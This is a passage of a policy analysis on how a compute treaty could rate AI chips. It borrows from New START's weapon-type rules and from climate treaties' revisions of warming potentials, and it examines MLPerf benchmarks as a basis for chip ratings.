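Russia accepted that New START covered its Avangard glider, which could have been a hard case because, unlike an ordinary warhead, it can manoeuvre after a missile releases it at very high speed. According to Dahlgren's *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States* (2019), Avangard was designed to fit on the SS-19, the missile that had caused the argument over "heavy" missiles in the 1970s. From 24 to 26 November 2019, Russian officers showed the system to American inspectors to keep the treaty "viable and effective", according to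 the Defence Ministry statement in TASS's *Russia demonstrates Avangard hypersonic missile system to US* (2019). Russia put it on combat duty the following month, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Warns Time Running Out for New START* reported. The exhibition procedure therefore worked for a new technology when relations were already bad, though the weapon used a familiar missile and Putin was proud to show it off.

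Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said that it would still observe the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep the limits for a while, but, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States wasn't interested in limits that left out China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcasters Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but according to Kommersant, the two countries were left without even an unspoken understanding.

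Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reported no concrete agreement on arms control. China still wants the two larger powers to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that arms control talks would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that China has barely any agreements with the United States even on reducing nuclear risks. American officials know how to run an exhibition because they spent decades doing it with Moscow, but they would have very little to build on with Beijing.

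### A new-type test for accelerators

A compute treaty could adapt START's sequence. This is a proposal, and the percentages are only illustrative.

The maker's government would notify the other parties when the first working samples of a new chip came back from the factory. Before the chip went on sale, the government would send them a specification sheet listing the chip's dense speed in every number format, its memory bandwidth and capacity, the speed of its links to other chips, and the number and area of its dies. It would then supply sample chips for testing, with the servers and software needed to run them. The parties would then agree on a rating and add the chip to the treaty's list.

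A chip would be a new type if it differed from every listed type in at least one of these respects:

- a number format that the listed type lacks
- peak speed in any format, by 5% or more
- memory bandwidth, memory capacity or link speed, by 10% or more
- the number of compute dies.

A chip that differed from a listed type by less than that would be a variant and keep the listed type's rating. Inspectors would compare each variant with the original specification sheet, not with the previous variant. Otherwise a maker could raise a chip's speed by 4% five times, for a total of 22%, without triggering a review.

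The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory, so it would be a new type. The parties would then have to examine it and consider whether faster memory deserved a higher rating. If they rated chips by TPP, they would still give it the same rating as the H100.

The B300 would also be a new type, because its FP4 speed in the eight-chip server is 50% higher than the B200's. A test of FP16 speed alone would have counted the B300 as a B200. Requiring two features to change together, as START did for throw-weight, would probably be a mistake for chips, because makers can improve one part of a chip and leave the rest alone. Nvidia's A800 differed from the A100 only in having slower links, so a two-feature rule could have counted them as the same type.

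Neither pair is a hard test of the margins, because the differences are so large. The B200 itself is a harder case. It is 11% faster in Nvidia's 72-chip rack than in the eight-chip server, so a 5% rule would make the same chip two types. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has the same problem, with a 14% difference in FP8 speed between the server and the cabinet. The simplest solution is to borrow the type rule from the missile treaties and count every chip at the highest speed its maker lists for any product on sale that contains it. A government with 100,000 B200s in eight-chip servers would then be counted as having about 111,000. It would object, but otherwise inspectors would have to track which server each chip is in.

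Slower versions need a different rule. A maker could sell a chip with some circuits disabled and ask for a lower rating. The parties could follow the rule for bombers and refuse unless a physical difference kept the chip from doing the faster version's work. They could also copy START's minimum. Suppose the best listed chip gets 20 TPP from each square millimetre of silicon, and a new chip has 800 square millimetres. If the minimum were 40% of the best chip's density, the new chip would be rated at no less than 6,400 TPP. This would stop some evasion, but it would overrate chips that use most of their silicon for something other than arithmetic, such as the memory built into a Groq 3.

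### Where missiles and chips differ

Inspectors can measure the length of a missile's first stage, which won't change after the inspection. Looking at a chip establishes much less, because its speed depends on its clock rate, power supply, cooling and software, and the maker can change some of these later. The outside of the package also doesn't show which number formats the chip can process quickly. Inspectors would have to run the samples, and the result would partly depend on whose software they used.

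A missile's development is also harder to hide than a chip's. A long-range missile has to be flight-tested, and other countries can observe the tests. The Americans knew that the SS-25 existed, whatever the Soviets called it. Engineers can test a chip indoors, where other countries can't see it. Notification of a prototype would therefore depend more on the honesty of the maker's government, at least until the chip went on sale. A company like Google that makes chips for its own data centres might never sell them separately.

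Trade secrets are probably the most serious obstacle. The START exhibitions let inspectors measure the outside of a missile without seeing its guidance system or warhead design. A competitor would have far more to study in a working chip, and that competitor might be in the country that receives the sample. Huawei would have good reason to object to handing unreleased chips to Americans. Nvidia's samples would also raise a legal problem. The B200 is above both limits in the January 2026 rule, so Washington would have to make an exception to its export controls before Beijing could test one in China.

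## How does climate law revise its exchange rates between gases?

START's parties had to agree how many warheads to count for each type of missile. Climate negotiators have a problem closer to rating chips, because they put several gases under one limit. They need an exchange rate between a tonne of one gas and a tonne of another, and scientists keep recalculating those rates.

Under the UN climate treaties, governments adopt new exchange rates slowly, and the Kyoto Protocol barred them from applying a new rate to limits they had already agreed. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lists its exchange rates in annexes, and the parties can change these rates with a decision that binds all of them.

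### Global warming potential

The usual exchange rate is the *global warming potential*, or GWP. It compares the effect of releasing one tonne of a gas with the effect of releasing one tonne of carbon dioxide:

GWP = (heating from one tonne of the gas, summed over H years) ÷ (heating from one tonne of carbon dioxide, summed over H years)

"Heating" here means radiative forcing, the change a gas makes to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. H is the time horizon. Multiplying a country's emissions of a gas by that gas's GWP converts them to carbon dioxide equivalents, which officials can add across gases. *Table A-1 to Subpart A of Part 98*, part of the US emissions reporting rules, lists 100-year GWPs of 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide.

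The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, presented GWPs in its first report in 1990. According to *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), a report by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the panel knew of no universally accepted way to combine the relevant factors and used GWP as a simple approach to illustrate the difficulties. The panel gave values for 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and said none of the three had special significance. A few years later governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol, and they have used it ever since.

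The panel updates the values in its major reports. Some changes come from better knowledge of how long a gas lasts or of its side effects, such as the ozone that methane helps to form. Others happen because the atmosphere has changed. As carbon dioxide builds up, each further tonne adds less heating, which shrinks the denominator and tends to raise the value of every other gas. A chip rating based on speed relative to an H100 would also depend on changes in its reference. If engineers wrote better software for the H100 alone, every other chip's rating would fall.

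Methane's value was slightly lower in the panel's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) than in the Fifth (2013), and nitrous oxide's was about the same. Governments have written binding limits with such values even though the scientists who presented them to governments put the uncertainty at around 40%, so a methane value of 28 could be anywhere from about 17 to 39. The values have changed by less than that from one report to the next.

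### Kyoto's rule on revisions

The Kyoto Protocol limited developed countries' emissions in a first "commitment period" from 2008 to 2012. Under Article 5(3) of the treaty (United Nations, 1997), the IPCC accepts exchange rates between gases on scientific grounds, and governments then agree to use them. Governments must regularly review these rates and revise them where appropriate, drawing on the IPCC's work and on advice from the climate convention's scientific committee. But a revised rate applies only to limits for commitment periods that governments adopt after the revision. Article 5(2) has the same rule for revised methods of estimating emissions.

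An example shows what this rule prevents. A country emits 100 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide and 4 Mt of methane a year, and the agreed value for methane rises from 21 to 25 and then to 28. (The two lower values are illustrative.)

| Value for methane | Carbon dioxide (Mt) | Methane, as carbon dioxide (Mt) | Total (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100 | 84 | 184 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 28 | 100 | 112 | 212 |

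The country's total goes up by 15% although it emits exactly what it did before.

Kyoto set each country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five for the five-year period. If the country in the example had these emissions in its base year and promised to cut them by 5%, its limit with methane at 21 would be 174.8 Mt a year. If its emissions then stayed the same, it would be about 5% over. If the parties also raised methane to 28 when counting its current emissions, but didn't recalculate the limit, it would be 21% over.

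Governments can avoid this by recalculating the base year with the new value. The base becomes 212 Mt, the limit becomes 201.4 Mt, and the country is again 5% over the limit.

A revision can still do harm when the base year is recalculated. If the country had instead met its limit by cutting 10 Mt of carbon dioxide and leaving its methane alone, it would emit 174 Mt with methane at 21, just inside the limit of 174.8. With methane at 28 and the base year recalculated, it would emit 202 Mt against a limit of 201.4. It would then be in breach because the parties raised the value of the gas it had decided not to cut. Article 5(3) protects governments that made such choices in good faith, but it means everyone has to keep using an old value until the limits expire.

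### From scientific report to legal use

UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, the secretariat's history of the subject, records when governments adopted each set of values. The table covers the main decisions.

| IPCC report | Decision to use its 100-year values | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 1997 | Kyoto limits for 2008–2012 |
| Fourth (2007) | 2011 | Kyoto limits for the second period, from 2013 |
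| Fourth (2007) | 2013 | developed countries' annual inventories, from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 2018 | reporting under the Paris Agreement |
| Fifth (2013) | 2022 | all reporting under the climate convention, by the end of 2024 |
| Sixth (2021) | none yet | none yet |

New exchange rates became mandatory six to thirteen years after the reports that published them, depending on the use. Slow diplomacy explains only part of the delay. Governments adopted the 1995 values within two years, but for a period that was still a decade away. They skipped the values in the 2001 Third Assessment Report, and in 2002 they told developed and developing countries to keep using the 1995 values.

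The Fifth Assessment values took longer to agree on. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, so governments mainly had to agree on how to report emissions. In 2018 they decided to use the Fifth Assessment's table, or values from a later report if they agreed on one. But that table had a separate value for methane from fossil sources, which includes the carbon that methane leaves behind and is meant for cases where nobody has counted that carbon elsewhere. Negotiators had overlooked or postponed the question of which value to use for methane, one of the most important gases, and didn't specify until 2021 that they were leaving out the fossil value. The MIRI draft leaves a similar question open about number formats.

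For almost ten years, governments also used different values from one another. Developed countries moved to the Fourth Assessment values in 2015, while the guidance for developing countries still specified the 1995 values. Two countries with identical emissions could therefore report different totals. The 2022 decision put all countries on the same values by 31 December 2024.

Negotiators disagreed over how to prepare for the next revision. A June 2022 UNFCCC draft included a phrase that would have based any further decision on 100-year GWPs from a later IPCC report, but the phrase was in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The advance text of the final decision, UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, omits the phrase. Governments promised only to consider by 2028 whether the values need updating, so they can keep the old numbers or choose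 a different metric.

Little has happened since. The scientific committee did not have common metrics on its June 2026 agenda, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026), and was still waiting for governments to agree on a timeline for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. It plans to take up metrics again in June 2027. The Kyoto parties had asked for a broader assessment of which metric to use for a third commitment period, but they deferred it in 2016 and will return to it only if they start considering such a period.

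If governments did adopt the Sixth Assessment values in 2028, those values would already be seven years old.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol uses a similar unit, ozone-depleting potential, which measures a chemical's effect on the ozone layer relative to that of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFC-11 counts as 1.0 and halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, as 10.0. The parties limit each country's weighted total for a group of similar chemicals, so a country can use more of one chemical in a group if it uses less of another.

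The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has two procedures for changing its lists. The faster one is called an adjustment. The parties can use it to change the potential of a chemical that is already on a list, or to tighten the schedule for phasing it out. It has these steps:

1. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting.
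2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they have exhausted every effort, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change takes effect six months after the official notice of it goes out, unless the parties decide otherwise, and it binds every party.

The whole process can take little more than a year, and no parliament has to ratify the result. (Whether voting could settle disputes in a treaty with very few members is a separate question.)

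The parties have changed a listed value at least once. In 1995 the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. This is a weak precedent for cutting a chip's rating by 14%, because the change didn't affect how much methyl bromide developed countries could consume. Methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, and each developed country's limit was a percentage of its own consumption in 1991. A country that consumed 1,000 tonnes that year had a limit of 700 weighted tonnes under the old value and 600 under the new one, and both allow 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide. The parties therefore had very little reason to fight over the number. Their adjustments of 1997 and 1999 changed deadlines and baselines but not the potentials.

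Scientists kept revising their estimates. An archived US Environmental Protection Agency page, *Class II Ozone-depleting Substances*, lists the treaty's potentials in one column and figures from a 2006 scientific assessment in another. The legal number and the best scientific estimate can both remain in use for years.

Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties have also been able to adjust warming potentials. The amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced the ozone-damaging ones but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* (2016) sets limits in carbon dioxide equivalents and requires every party to calculate them with the listed warming potentials. Most developed countries had to reach 90% of their baseline in 2019 and 60% in 2024, and must reach 15% in 2036.

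These values matter much more than methyl bromide's did, because those for the main group of HFCs range from 53 to 9,810. An allowance of one million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent covers about 700 tonnes of HFC-134a (listed at 1,430) or about 1,480 tonnes of HFC-32 (listed at 675). If the parties raised HFC-32's value by a tenth, the same allowance would cover only about 1,350 tonnes. Recalculating the baselines wouldn't help a country that had switched from HFC-134a to HFC-32.

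The annexes in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) have the same warming potentials as the 2016 amendment, but three years is too short to conclude much from this. The 2022 scientific ozone assessment, in the annex hosted by NOAA (2022), updated its climate values, but such updates don't change the treaty's list until the parties adopt them. The known change to an ozone potential affected almost nothing, so it shows that parties can revise a rating quickly, but not that they will when the revision hurts one of them.

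Adding a new chemical requires the slower procedure, an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, 25 parties had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment in July 2026, almost ten years after it was adopted. Negotiators of a compute treaty would need to depart from the Montreal Protocol on this point, because new chips will arrive constantly and the list would never catch up if each one needed an amendment. Adding a chip should be at least as easy as re-rating one.

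The annexes also include two default rules. For some chemicals, scientists could give only a range for the ozone potential, such as 0.01 to 0.28, and the parties must use the highest value. A chemical listed without a warming potential, however, counts as zero in carbon dioxide equivalents until the parties adopt a value. The zero probably does little harm, because the annex has warming potentials for the compounds it marks as the most commercially viable. A default of zero for chips would do serious harm, because a government whose newest accelerator counted for nothing could drag out the talks on its rating. The highest-value rule is the better one to copy, since it gives the maker's government a reason to supply data that would narrow the range.

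### Which countries a metric favours

Scientists can calculate a GWP, but whether 100 years is the right horizon depends on what governments want. The climate convention's scientific committee acknowledged in 2011 that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that another metric might be better for some goals.

The choice of metric also shifts the burden between countries. Suppose the country in the earlier example has a neighbour that emits 200 Mt of carbon dioxide and no methane. If a tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the neighbour is the larger emitter. At 25 the two are equal, and at 28 the neighbour is the smaller emitter. Shortening the time horizon changes the comparison far more, because methane does most of its heating in the first few decades while carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. If the 20-year value were 84, three times the 100-year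 value of 28, the methane emitter's total would be 436 Mt and the neighbour's share of their combined emissions would fall from 49% to 31%.

Other metrics distribute the burden differently. Global temperature change potential (GTP) compares the gases' effects on temperature at the end of the period, rather than their total heating over it. Over 100 years, this makes methane count for much less, because most of it has left the atmosphere by then.

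A newer metric, GWP*, treats a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions as roughly equivalent to a single release of carbon dioxide. This is because warming from carbon dioxide depends on total emissions to date, while warming from a short-lived gas depends mostly on annual emissions. When methane emissions fall, GWP* reflects the resulting decline in warming, whereas the 100-year GWP wrongly shows methane's contribution still growing.

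But under GWP*, a rich country with a huge cattle herd and slowly falling methane emissions would look good, while a poor country with a small but growing herd would look bad. GWP* also makes "net zero" a weaker promise. Temperatures would only roughly stabilise if the world reached net zero as measured by GWP*, whereas they would decline if it reached net zero by the 100-year GWP, as long as it had cut carbon dioxide more strongly than methane.

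Governments are unlikely to ignore any of this when they choose a metric, though these examples don't show how much it has influenced their positions. Their 2022 compromise uses the 100-year GWP for the official total and lets any country publish a second total in another metric, such as GTP, if it names the values and the IPCC report they came from. Parties to a compute treaty could likewise apply the cap to TPP and also report the total memory bandwidth of their chips. They would then have several years of figures when they debated whether bandwidth should count.

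### What would carry over to chips

Climate law's basic bookkeeping also works well for compute treaties. If the parties re-rate a chip, they have to use the new rating to recalculate any baseline that includes it, or their records will show increases and reductions that never happened. Separating the technical calculation from the political decision to adopt it also makes sense. Kyoto's rule that revisions apply only to later limits is harder to apply to chips, because a chip that a party already owns keeps computing in later periods.

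Climate law also tolerates bad exchange rates better than a compute treaty could. Kyoto's limits were percentages of each country's own past emissions, so an error in methane's value affected both the baseline and the current total, and much of it cancelled out as long as the mix of gases stayed similar. Under a cap in absolute units, the error would not cancel out. If the parties rated Huawei chips 40% too high, China would lose more than a quarter of the chips it could hold. Setting each cap as a percentage of what a party held on a given date would restore some protection, but only until the party replaced its chips with a different mix. It would also lock in any lead the United States had on that date, which China would surely refuse.

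A bigger difference is that chips change faster than the scientific value for methane. The official methane value can stay the same for a decade without much harm because the scientific value barely changes. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. If a treaty took as long to adopt the H100's rating as governments took to put the Fifth Assessment values into general use, the rating would take effect in 2033.

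Farmers can't alter methane to give it a lower GWP but the same effect on the climate. Chemical companies can choose which refrigerants to make, but switching to one with a lower GWP is usually a real improvement, which the Kigali limits are meant to encourage. Nvidia's A800, by contrast, got under an American limit while staying about as useful for many tasks.

Methane is also the same gas in every laboratory, so scientists in any country can measure its properties and publish them. But most figures for an unreleased Nvidia or Huawei chip come from its maker, and no equivalent of the IPCC checks them.

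## Can a test workload stay representative as AI changes?

Anyone who has a chip can time it on a real AI task. A treaty could base its ratings on such tests instead of makers' specification sheets, and the ratings would then reflect the memory, software and number formats that TPP handles badly. But the parties would have to choose the tasks, and AI developers keep changing what they use chips for.

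### From test results to a rating

As a proposal, it would work like this. The parties agree on a set of reference workloads, which are standard AI tasks such as training a particular model. They measure a new chip's speed on each one and divide it by the speed of a reference chip, say the H100. A weighted geometric mean combines the results:

rating = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × …

Each r is the chip's relative speed on one workload and each w is that workload's weight. The weights add up to 1.

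Suppose a chip runs at 0.6 times the H100's speed in training and 1.2 times the H100's speed in memory-bound inference. With equal weights, its rating is 0.6^0.5 × 1.2^0.5, or 0.85. With weights of 20% for training and 80% for inference, its rating is 1.04. Under a cap of one million units, a party could hold about 1.18 million of these chips with the first weights and 960,000 with the second.

Another problem with an ordinary average is that it depends on which chip is the reference. With equal weights, this chip averages 0.90 of an H100. If the parties made this chip the reference instead, the H100 would score 1.67 and 0.83. Its average would be 1.25, making this chip worth 0.80 of an H100. The geometric mean gives 0.85 either way. Chipmakers already use the geometric mean in their marketing. Intel, for example, advertised a geometric-mean gain of about 1.9 times for a new processor.

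Owners can assign each chip to the task it suits best, whatever average the treaty uses. A party with both types would train on its H100s and keep the other chips for inference, where they would do 41% more work per treaty unit than H100s.

### How MLPerf measures speed

MLPerf, which dates from 2018, is the best-known set of tests of this kind. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs the tests and publishes results for training and inference, each about twice a year. According to Gimlet Labs (2026), a member company, a working group picks the model and the data set, sets rules on what submitters may change, and measures how fast the hardware runs the model.

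The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality target. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that each result is an average of several runs, excluding the fastest and slowest. These averages still vary by very roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for the others, so a 5% gap between two chips may be noise. The closed division requires everyone to use the same model, while the open division allows other models. Peers review the submissions, and MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates a result after publishing it. A treaty would need something like the closed division, because speeds measured on different models are a poor guide to the exchange rate between two chips.

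MLPerf handles differences in number format well. Submitters to its June 2026 training round used several FP4 methods, including AMD's first for training (AMD, 2026), but every run had to reach the same accuracy threshold (MLCommons, 2026). If a format is too coarse for the task, the run misses the threshold or takes longer to reach it, so nobody has to decide in advance how much an FP4 operation is worth.

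The runs are short, though. Nvidia's Rubin chips finished one in about four minutes, and MLCommons built another from a "representative sliver" of a full training run to keep costs down. A format that reaches the target in such a test might still cause problems over months of training.

MLPerf also tests complete systems, so the number of chips affects the result. On the DeepSeek-V3 test, 1,024 of Nvidia's B300s took 8.03 minutes and 8,192 took 1.53 minutes. Eight times as many chips were only 5.2 times as fast, so each chip was about a third slower in the larger system. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* warns that even results from small systems are not pure chip comparisons, since server design, networking and software all affect them. A treaty would have to specify the number of chips in each test as well as the model.

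### Measured speed and specifications

The training round of November 2026 was the first to include Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the B300, with both chips in 72-chip racks and the same number of chips on each side:

| Test | Rubin's speed per chip (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (large language model) | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (small language model) | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small language model) | 1.6 |
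| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 1.4 |

The equally weighted geometric mean is 1.56. On the specification sheets, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B300 in FP16, 3.5 times in FP8 and 2.3 times in FP4, and it has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. The measured training speedup is therefore close to the FP16 ratio and well below the others. Under one reading of the MIRI draft, each chip would be rated by its highest TPP, so a Rubin would count as 2.3 B300s, about 50% more than the measured ratio.

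This doesn't quite refute TPP, because the figures come from the vendor and the chip's software is new, so the gap may narrow. Inference results also look very different. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims that Rubin has up to 3.7 times the B300's throughput on the inference tests of September 2026. "Up to" suggests that 3.7 isn't typical, but if it were, Rubin would be worth 1.9 B300s with a 20% weight on inference and 3.1 with an 80% weight, so the choice of weights would matter more than any measurement error.

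A treaty body would also have to read the headline numbers carefully. Nvidia claims a more than tenfold gain on a new MLPerf suite for AI agents (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). That gain is in throughput per watt, so the body can't convert it into a rating per chip without knowing how much power each system used.

### Six of seven tests in seventeen months

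MLCommons replaces its tests often. These are the changes to the training suite in 2025 and 2026:

| Round | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3, ResNet-50 |
| November 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, FLUX.1 | BERT-large, Stable Diffusion v2 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 20B | R-GAT, RetinaNet |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.5 397B, DLRMv4 | Llama 3.1 405B, DLRM-dcnv2 |

Comparing Nvidia's lists of tests for November 2025, June 2026 and November 2026 shows which tests were dropped in 2026. Each of the last three rounds replaced two of the seven tests, which is a moderate pace, but the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B was the only test from June 2025 still in use in November 2026.

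MLCommons changed its tests as the industry's models changed. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AI Inference v5.0 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3 because it was closer to current language models. Llama 3.1 405B itself lasted only three rounds. AMD, which led the design of the Llama 3.1 8B test, called its predecessor, BERT, obsolete. MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* (2025) explains that image models had grown several times larger and changed architecture since the consortium added Stable Diffusion v2 in 2023.

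DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B are *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each fragment of text through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each fragment. MLCommons noted that all the major new generative models of the previous two years worked similarly. Google described the Qwen3.5 test, which added reinforcement learning, as MLPerf's first test of the kind of training used for AI agents.

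The inference suite changed even faster. In April 2026, five of its eleven data-centre tests were new or updated, according to MLCommons (2026). The additions included the suite's first test of video generation and a test in which a model turns Shopify product listings into structured data. The DeepSeek-R1 test gained a version that allows *speculative decoding*, in which the system guesses the next several fragments of text and then checks them together. This makes better use of each read of the weights, so it changes how much memory bandwidth matters.

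### A fixed set or a rotating one

If the parties kept one set of workloads for the life of the treaty, ratings would stay comparable because every chip would take the same tests, but the tests would become irrelevant as AI changed. MLPerf's early rounds included a program that learned to play Go and a translation model whose design developers have since largely abandoned. If a treaty had adopted those tests, its parties would still be rating chips on them, and designers could build chips that did poorly on the old tasks but well on new ones.

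A fixed test can also become too small. In June 2026, Nvidia's fastest run of the Llama 2 fine-tuning test took 24 seconds on 512 chips. In a run that short, delays between chips can take up much of the time, so a faster chip may barely improve the result.

Rotating the workloads keeps them relevant but makes ratings from different years hard to compare. The usual remedy is for the parties to run the old and new sets on the same chips. The ratio between the results, called a *link factor*, converts scores on the new set into the old units.

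Suppose chip A is rated 2.5 on the old set, where the H100 counts as 1. The new set uses A as its reference, so A scores 1.0 and the link factor is 2.5. A new chip, C, scores 2.0 on the new set, which gives it a rating of 5.0. If chip B was rated 0.8 on the old set and scores 0.4 on the new one, linking through B gives a factor of 2.0 and C's rating drops to 4.0. Using the geometric mean of the two factors gives C a rating of about 4.5. American officials also found that the result depended on the choice of chip when they converted their CTP thresholds to APP.

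The Rubin results give a rough check on the size of this problem. Rubin is 1.53 times as fast as a B300 by geometric mean on the three tests already in the suite in 2025, and 1.58 times as fast on the four added in 2026. The link factor between the two groups is therefore 0.97, and a 3% difference is well within the noise. So rotating the tests need not disrupt the ratings, at least for two successive chips from the same maker with similar designs. The two groups of tests could differ much more in a comparison of an Nvidia chip with a Huawei chip that has a very different balance of arithmetic and bandwidth.

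Small errors can also compound. If the parties replaced part of the set twice a year and each link were 3% too high, ratings would be 27% too high after four years. Replacing tests less often would help, as would retesting the oldest chips on each new set instead of relying on the chain of factors. Retesting would require the parties to preserve working examples of those chips, along with the old models and data.

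### Better software on the same chips

Measured speed also rises while the hardware stays the same. According to Hardwareluxx, AMD's results in the November 2026 training round improved by about 20% on unchanged hardware, and Nvidia's improved by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. Nvidia credits software with gains of up to 1.6 times between the inference rounds of April and September. A year earlier, Nvidia had trained Llama 3.1 405B 45% faster than in the previous round with 2.6% more Blackwell chips, or about 41% faster per chip.

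These changes are large for a rating that is supposed to describe a chip. Ratings would stay the same if software improved every chip as much as the reference chip, but it rarely does. If a year of software updates made the reference chip 20% faster and another chip 85% faster, the second chip's rating would rise by 54% with no change to either chip's hardware.

New chips probably have the most to gain from software improvements. Soon after the November round, Nvidia reported faster Rubin times on three of the seven tests with newer software, though MLCommons had not verified these reruns. A rating from a chip's first round would therefore tend to be too low, especially for Huawei's chips. The parties would at least have to record the software version and date with every rating.

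MLPerf tracks such changes poorly because it publishes results only every few months, and only for chips that companies choose to enter. A treaty body could instead keep a few machines of each type and rerun the same workloads every week with current software. This would show when a gain arrived and whether progress had levelled off. Running old and new software on the same machine would also separate the software's contribution from the hardware's. The body would also keep testing older chips, such as the H100. Chipmakers have little commercial reason to do so, but a treaty would need good figures for the chips that parties already own in large numbers.

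### Tuning to the test

Makers may tune their software to the test models, so that chips do better on the tests than on real work. The wide spread in Nvidia's gains is consistent with this, though it could equally mean that some models had more room for improvement. Heavy tuning is partly welcome for a treaty, because the rating should reflect what a chip can do in expert hands, and large AI developers also tune their software to their own models. It is a problem only if the gains don't carry over to real work.

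Companies enter MLPerf to make their chips look fast, but a treaty would mostly reward making them look slow, because a government near its cap could then hold more of them. Such a government could submit careless code, or software that recognised the test models and slowed down. MLPerf developed its rules and reviews for companies with the opposite motive. Its free reference code wouldn't expose a slow submission, because it is only a starting point. MLPerf's *Reference implementations of training benchmarks* warned that the code was not fully optimised or meant for real performance measurement.

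Testers could keep some test items secret until the day of the test, since software can't recognise a model that its developers have never seen. But the software also wouldn't be tuned for an unfamiliar model, so the result would partly measure how well a chipmaker's general tools handle new models. Nvidia's tools are more mature than Huawei's, so its chips would probably get relatively high ratings, while Huawei's would be rated below the performance their owners could eventually achieve. Each item would also be secret for only one test.

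Undisclosed test items seem better used as a check than counted in the rating. They could be variations on the published tasks, such as the same type of model in a different size or with longer prompts. If a chip ran these much faster than the published versions, the other parties would have good reason to ask why. A maker's advertising offers another check. The US government would have difficulty defending a reported gain of 20% if Nvidia were telling customers that Rubin trains a model twice as fast as the B300.

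### Would both sides accept the same tests?

No Chinese chipmaker, including Huawei, was among the 24 organisations that submitted inference results in April 2026 or the 24 that submitted training results in June, though Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, did submit inference results. China has its own test suites, including AISBench and FlagPerf. Its supercomputing centres have also largely stopped entering new machines in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Voluntary submission therefore looks like a weak basis for rating Chinese hardware.

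Comparing chips through a shared benchmark such as MLPerf works only moderately well among American companies. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google submitted no TPU to the September 2025 inference round and kept its newest one, Ironwood, out of the next. AMD skipped the DeepSeek-R1 test. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April 2026 results only partly comparable because the chipmakers had used different configurations, models and scenarios. When companies run the same test, the comparison can be useful, even between very different designs. On DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 Ironwoods took 1.70 minutes and the same number of B300s took 1.53, so an Ironwood had 0.90 times the performance of a B300 on that task. A treaty would have to require that every maker's chips be run on every test.

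The Chinese government would have reason to distrust MLPerf as an institution. Employees of AMD and Dell chair the inference working group, AMD led the design of one of the training tests, and American companies dominate the lists of submitters. The US government would presumably distrust a Chinese suite for similar reasons. The two governments may find it easier to agree on the models, because MLPerf already uses several Chinese ones. Its seven training tests include one that uses DeepSeek-V3 and one that uses Qwen3.5, and three of the five inference tests that were new or updated in April use models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The developers have published the weights of most of these models, so engineers in either country could run them without joining the other's consortium.

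The weights in the formula would be harder to settle. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has faster memory. Washington would therefore want to weight the decode stage of inference heavily, which would raise the Huawei chip's rating, and could argue that most AI computing now goes into serving models. Beijing would want to weight training heavily and could argue, just as fairly, that the treaty is meant to limit training.

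## What happens to chips already installed when ratings change?

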